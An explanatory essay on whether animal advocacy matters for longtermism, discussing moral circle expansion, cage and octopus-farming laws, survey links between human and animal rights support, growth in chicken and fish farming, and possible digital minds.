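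In 2013, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that changing values should be a priority for people trying to do the most good. One reason was that values change when people reflect on them, so later generations may abandon the values we promote, or reach the right view without us. Another was that campaigns for opposing values may cancel out. If an animal charity and an egg producers' association each spend a million dollars on advertisements, public opinion may stay the same, whereas both groups would benefit from a project that stopped an asteroid.

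*Animals and Longtermism* argues against relying on moral progress to take care of animals. Such progress probably depends on people spreading concern for animals now, so if everyone relied on it and did nothing, it wouldn't come. This is a good argument against everyone doing nothing, but it is weaker for one longtermist with limited money, who can reasonably ask how much difference one more campaigner would make.

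Widening the moral circle too far is also a risk. If a community shared its food equally with beings who turned out to have no claim to it, its members would go hungry for no reason. Anthis and Paez reply that societies have far more often excluded beings who matter than included beings who don't. We might be bad judges of that, because we measure past societies against our own circle. Anthis and Paez mention that some societies now care less than they used to about dead ancestors and supernatural beings. Most people today think those societies once included too much, but rarely list this among the moral errors of the past.

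### What if farming ends anyway?

Factory farming might disappear because companies learn to grow meat from cells more cheaply than farmers can raise animals. Browning and Veit reply that ending it sooner would still spare a huge number of animals. They are right, but even ten years is a short time to a longtermist, and the possibility that factory farming never ends could matter more. Suppose there is a small chance that it will last another 10,000 years. Reducing that chance by a tenth of a percentage point would prevent as much factory farming, in expectation, as ending it ten years early for certain.

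The reason farming ends may matter as well. If shoppers switch to cultivated meat because it is cheaper, they needn't change their minds about chickens. They would have no new objection if someone later found a profitable use for another kind of sentient being. Hens' suffering on farms would then no longer add to long-term harm, but people's values would be as much of a problem as before.

Browning and Veit discuss the more hopeful possibility that farming itself keeps people's attitudes to animals from improving. People who no longer eat animals would have less reason to think badly of them. The experiment with the cow and the lamb found only a small effect of this kind, but we can't infer from it what a society would think after fifty years without slaughterhouses.

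### Two aims and two kinds of work

Even if values are what matter, getting animals out of cages may not be the best way to change them. Tobias Baumann makes this point in *Longtermism and animal advocacy*, an essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering, which researches how to prevent severe suffering in the future. He thinks it would be a "remarkable coincidence" if the work that helps animals most today were also the best for the long term. Eliosoff's "suspicious convergence" applies to animal advocates too, since people who already campaign for hens should be wary of concluding that the same campaigns are also best for the far future.

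Baumann writes that whether a welfare reform comes in 2025 or 2030 matters much less for the long term, unless the reform leads to something else. The delay matters a great deal to the animals, since in a country with 100 million caged hens, five years means 500 million more hen-years in cages. Baumann accepts this, and thinks we should give some weight both to helping animals now and to improving the long term.

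A longtermist would worry more about the health of the animal movement, because a campaign that wins quickly but turns animal protection into a bitter party dispute could do lasting harm. Baumann also wants advocates to oppose speciesism rather than promote veganism, because concern must extend to insects and wild animals, and a vegan diet does little for animals that people don't eat. Browning and Veit add that if we aren't living at an especially influential time, it may be better to save money and build up knowledge for later.

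Anthis and Paez suggest campaigning for animals to become legal persons, which would directly help few animals but might set a precedent for artificial beings. But the Nonhuman Rights Project has lost such cases, and a lawyer arguing against rights for some future being could cite the Colorado ruling on elephants. In the courts, at least, the campaign may have made rights for future beings harder to win.

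### Human rights and animal rights in the United States

If concern for one kind of creature spreads to others, people who support rights for disadvantaged humans should be more likely to support rights for animals. Park and Valentino (2019) tested this in *Animals Are People Too*, using the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. About 30% of respondents agreed that animals should have the same moral rights as humans. People who wanted the government to help with medical bills were 55% more likely to agree than people who didn't, after allowing for politics, religion, income, education, age, race, sex and whether they worked with farm animals.

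Support for animal rights was also higher among people who accepted gay relationships, wanted more help for Black Americans or the poor, or thought that children born in the US to undocumented immigrants should be citizens. Willingness to vote for a woman as president made no clear difference, and wanting more help for Black Americans did not predict opposition to painful experiments on animals.

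Park and Valentino then compared laws in the fifty states and Washington, D.C. The Humane Society of the United States had scored each on animal protection, from 13 to 73 out of 100. The researchers allowed for wealth, religion, race, the size of the livestock industry and the vote for Barack Obama in 2012.

| Human rights measure | Comparison | Difference in animal protection score |
|---|---|---|
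| Laws on LGBT equality | Strong and weak states | 13 points |
| Hate crime laws | Strong and weak states | 14 points |
| Lower college fees for undocumented students | States with and without them | 9 points |
| Income limit for Medicaid, the health programme for the poor | Higher and lower limits | No clear difference |

These are large differences. But they come from 51 places at roughly one time, so we can't tell from them which laws came first, and one election result is a crude measure of a state's politics. Legislators who like regulation might pass both kinds of law without either leading to the other. Park and Valentino say the influence could also run from animals to humans.

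People can also support protections for animals while voting to restrict the rights of other people. On 4 November 2008, about 63% of California's voters approved Proposition 2, which required that hens, pregnant pigs and calves raised for veal have enough room to turn around. On the same day, 52% voted to ban same-sex marriage, so at least one voter in seven must have supported both measures.

### From hens to octopuses

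Laws against cages have spread from place to place. Switzerland had got rid of battery cages by 1992, and the EU passed a ban in 1999. California's Proposition 2 took effect in 2015 but gave no measurements, so producers could argue that a large enough cage was legal. Proposition 12, passed by voters in 2018, required cage-free housing for hens from 2022. It also covered eggs, pork and veal produced in other states and sold in California, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in 2023 against a challenge from pork producers.

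Park and Valentino report that seven states restricted battery cages by July 2018. Colorado, Nevada and Utah have since passed their own laws, although Utah is one of the most conservative states.

Self-interest probably helped. In 2010 California applied its hen rules to eggs from other states, which protected its own farmers from cheaper competitors. Farmers who have paid for cage-free barns have a reason to want everyone else to do the same. Economic pressure can also work against these laws. When bird flu had made eggs scarce and expensive in early 2025, Nevada suspended its cage-free law for 120 days. That July the federal government sued California over its egg rules, blaming them for higher prices.

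Legal protection has also extended from some species to others. Proposition 2 covered two kinds of mammal as well as hens, and the European campaign against cages includes rabbits, quail and ducks. In 2024 Washington State and California banned the farming of octopuses, which are much more distant from humans than any of these animals, and California also banned the sale of farmed octopus. Both states already had laws protecting hens. Those laws may have made lawmakers more willing to protect another species, or voters in these states may simply care about animals.

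The octopus bans cost little because neither state had an octopus farming industry to close. The industry may still begin elsewhere: the Spanish company Nueva Pescanova has sought permission for a farm in the Canary Islands that would produce about 3,000 tonnes of octopus a year. California's law cites octopuses' intelligence as well as their ability to suffer. The appeal to intelligence would do little to protect a less intelligent animal, just as Wise's case for apes did little for hens.

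### More kindness and more chickens

While these laws spread, animal farming grew. People killed about 40 billion chickens for food in 2000 and about 75 billion a year by the early 2020s. The number of farmed fish killed each year rose about ninefold between 1990 and 2019, to roughly 124 billion. Most chickens raised for meat live in crowded sheds rather than cages, so bans on hen cages don't help them.

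Anthis and Paez admit that the moral circle looks very different when measured by what people say than by what they choose. In one survey, 87% of American adults agreed that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort about as much as humans do. Yet the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at 5% or 6% since 1999, and about 99% of the country's farmed animals live on factory farms. They conclude that the circle has clearly narrowed when measured by people's choices.

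Browning and Veit reply that attitudes have improved and that things would be even worse if they hadn't. They attribute the growth in suffering to a larger human population and the spread of intensive farming to new countries. Population growth explains only part of the increase, because the average person also eats more chicken. If each person had kept eating as many chickens as in 2000, the total would have reached about 52 billion instead of 75 billion.

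Their reply could still be right, since without kinder attitudes Europe might have kept its battery cages. But better attitudes have so far changed how farmers keep some animals much more than how many animals people eat. Concern for the climate can even increase that number, because someone who replaces beef with chicken eats many more animals. One cow provides as much meat as more than a hundred chickens.

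Early rules may make the most difference in fish farming. Browning and Veit observe that the industry is young, so the standards governments set now could shape it for a long time. It is much easier to require more space in a fish farm before it is built than to make the owner rebuild it.

### People who put nature first

Widening the moral circle might also just move concern from one group to another. In earlier American studies of 985 people, more than a third gave animals and ecosystems greater moral worth than marginalised human groups. These people cared no more in total than those who ranked the human groups higher. They also tended to see more of a mind in animals and less of one in the human groups. If everyone were like this, a campaign for hens could reduce concern for refugees.

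Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (*Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, 2025) looked for the same pattern in surveys from dozens of countries, with 7,443 students in one set and 640,178 people in another. At least 25% of people valued nature over humans, and about 35% valued humans over nature.

The larger study found no consistent evidence that valuing nature leads people to value humans less. This helps Anthis and Paez's case, though people who put nature ahead of humans were somewhat more biased against outgroups. Surveys about nature are an imperfect test of what a campaign against cages would do, since a person who loves forests may care little about hens. Still, these surveys make it hard to believe that concern for one kind of being reliably brings concern for all the others.

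### Minds that aren't biological

Browning and Veit, Anthis and Paez, and *Animals and Longtermism* all consider the possibility that people will one day create computer programs that can suffer. There could be enormous numbers of them, with no faces or voices to arouse sympathy. People might exploit them for their usefulness, as they exploit chickens. Browning and Veit suggest that ignoring animals now could lock in human-centred values that would permanently exclude digital minds.

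Baumann says it isn't clear that concern for animals would carry over to artificial beings, and that campaigning for such beings directly might work better. *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* acknowledges that researchers know little about how people come to include AI systems in the moral circle. Suppose an animal campaign has a 10% chance of changing people's values, and that change then has a 10% chance of extending to digital minds. The campaign would have a 1% chance of helping digital minds, so a direct campaign with a 2% chance of success would be twice as likely to help them, though it wouldn't help animals. The direct campaign would also be harder to win than the bans on octopus farming were, because companies already earn a lot of money from AI.
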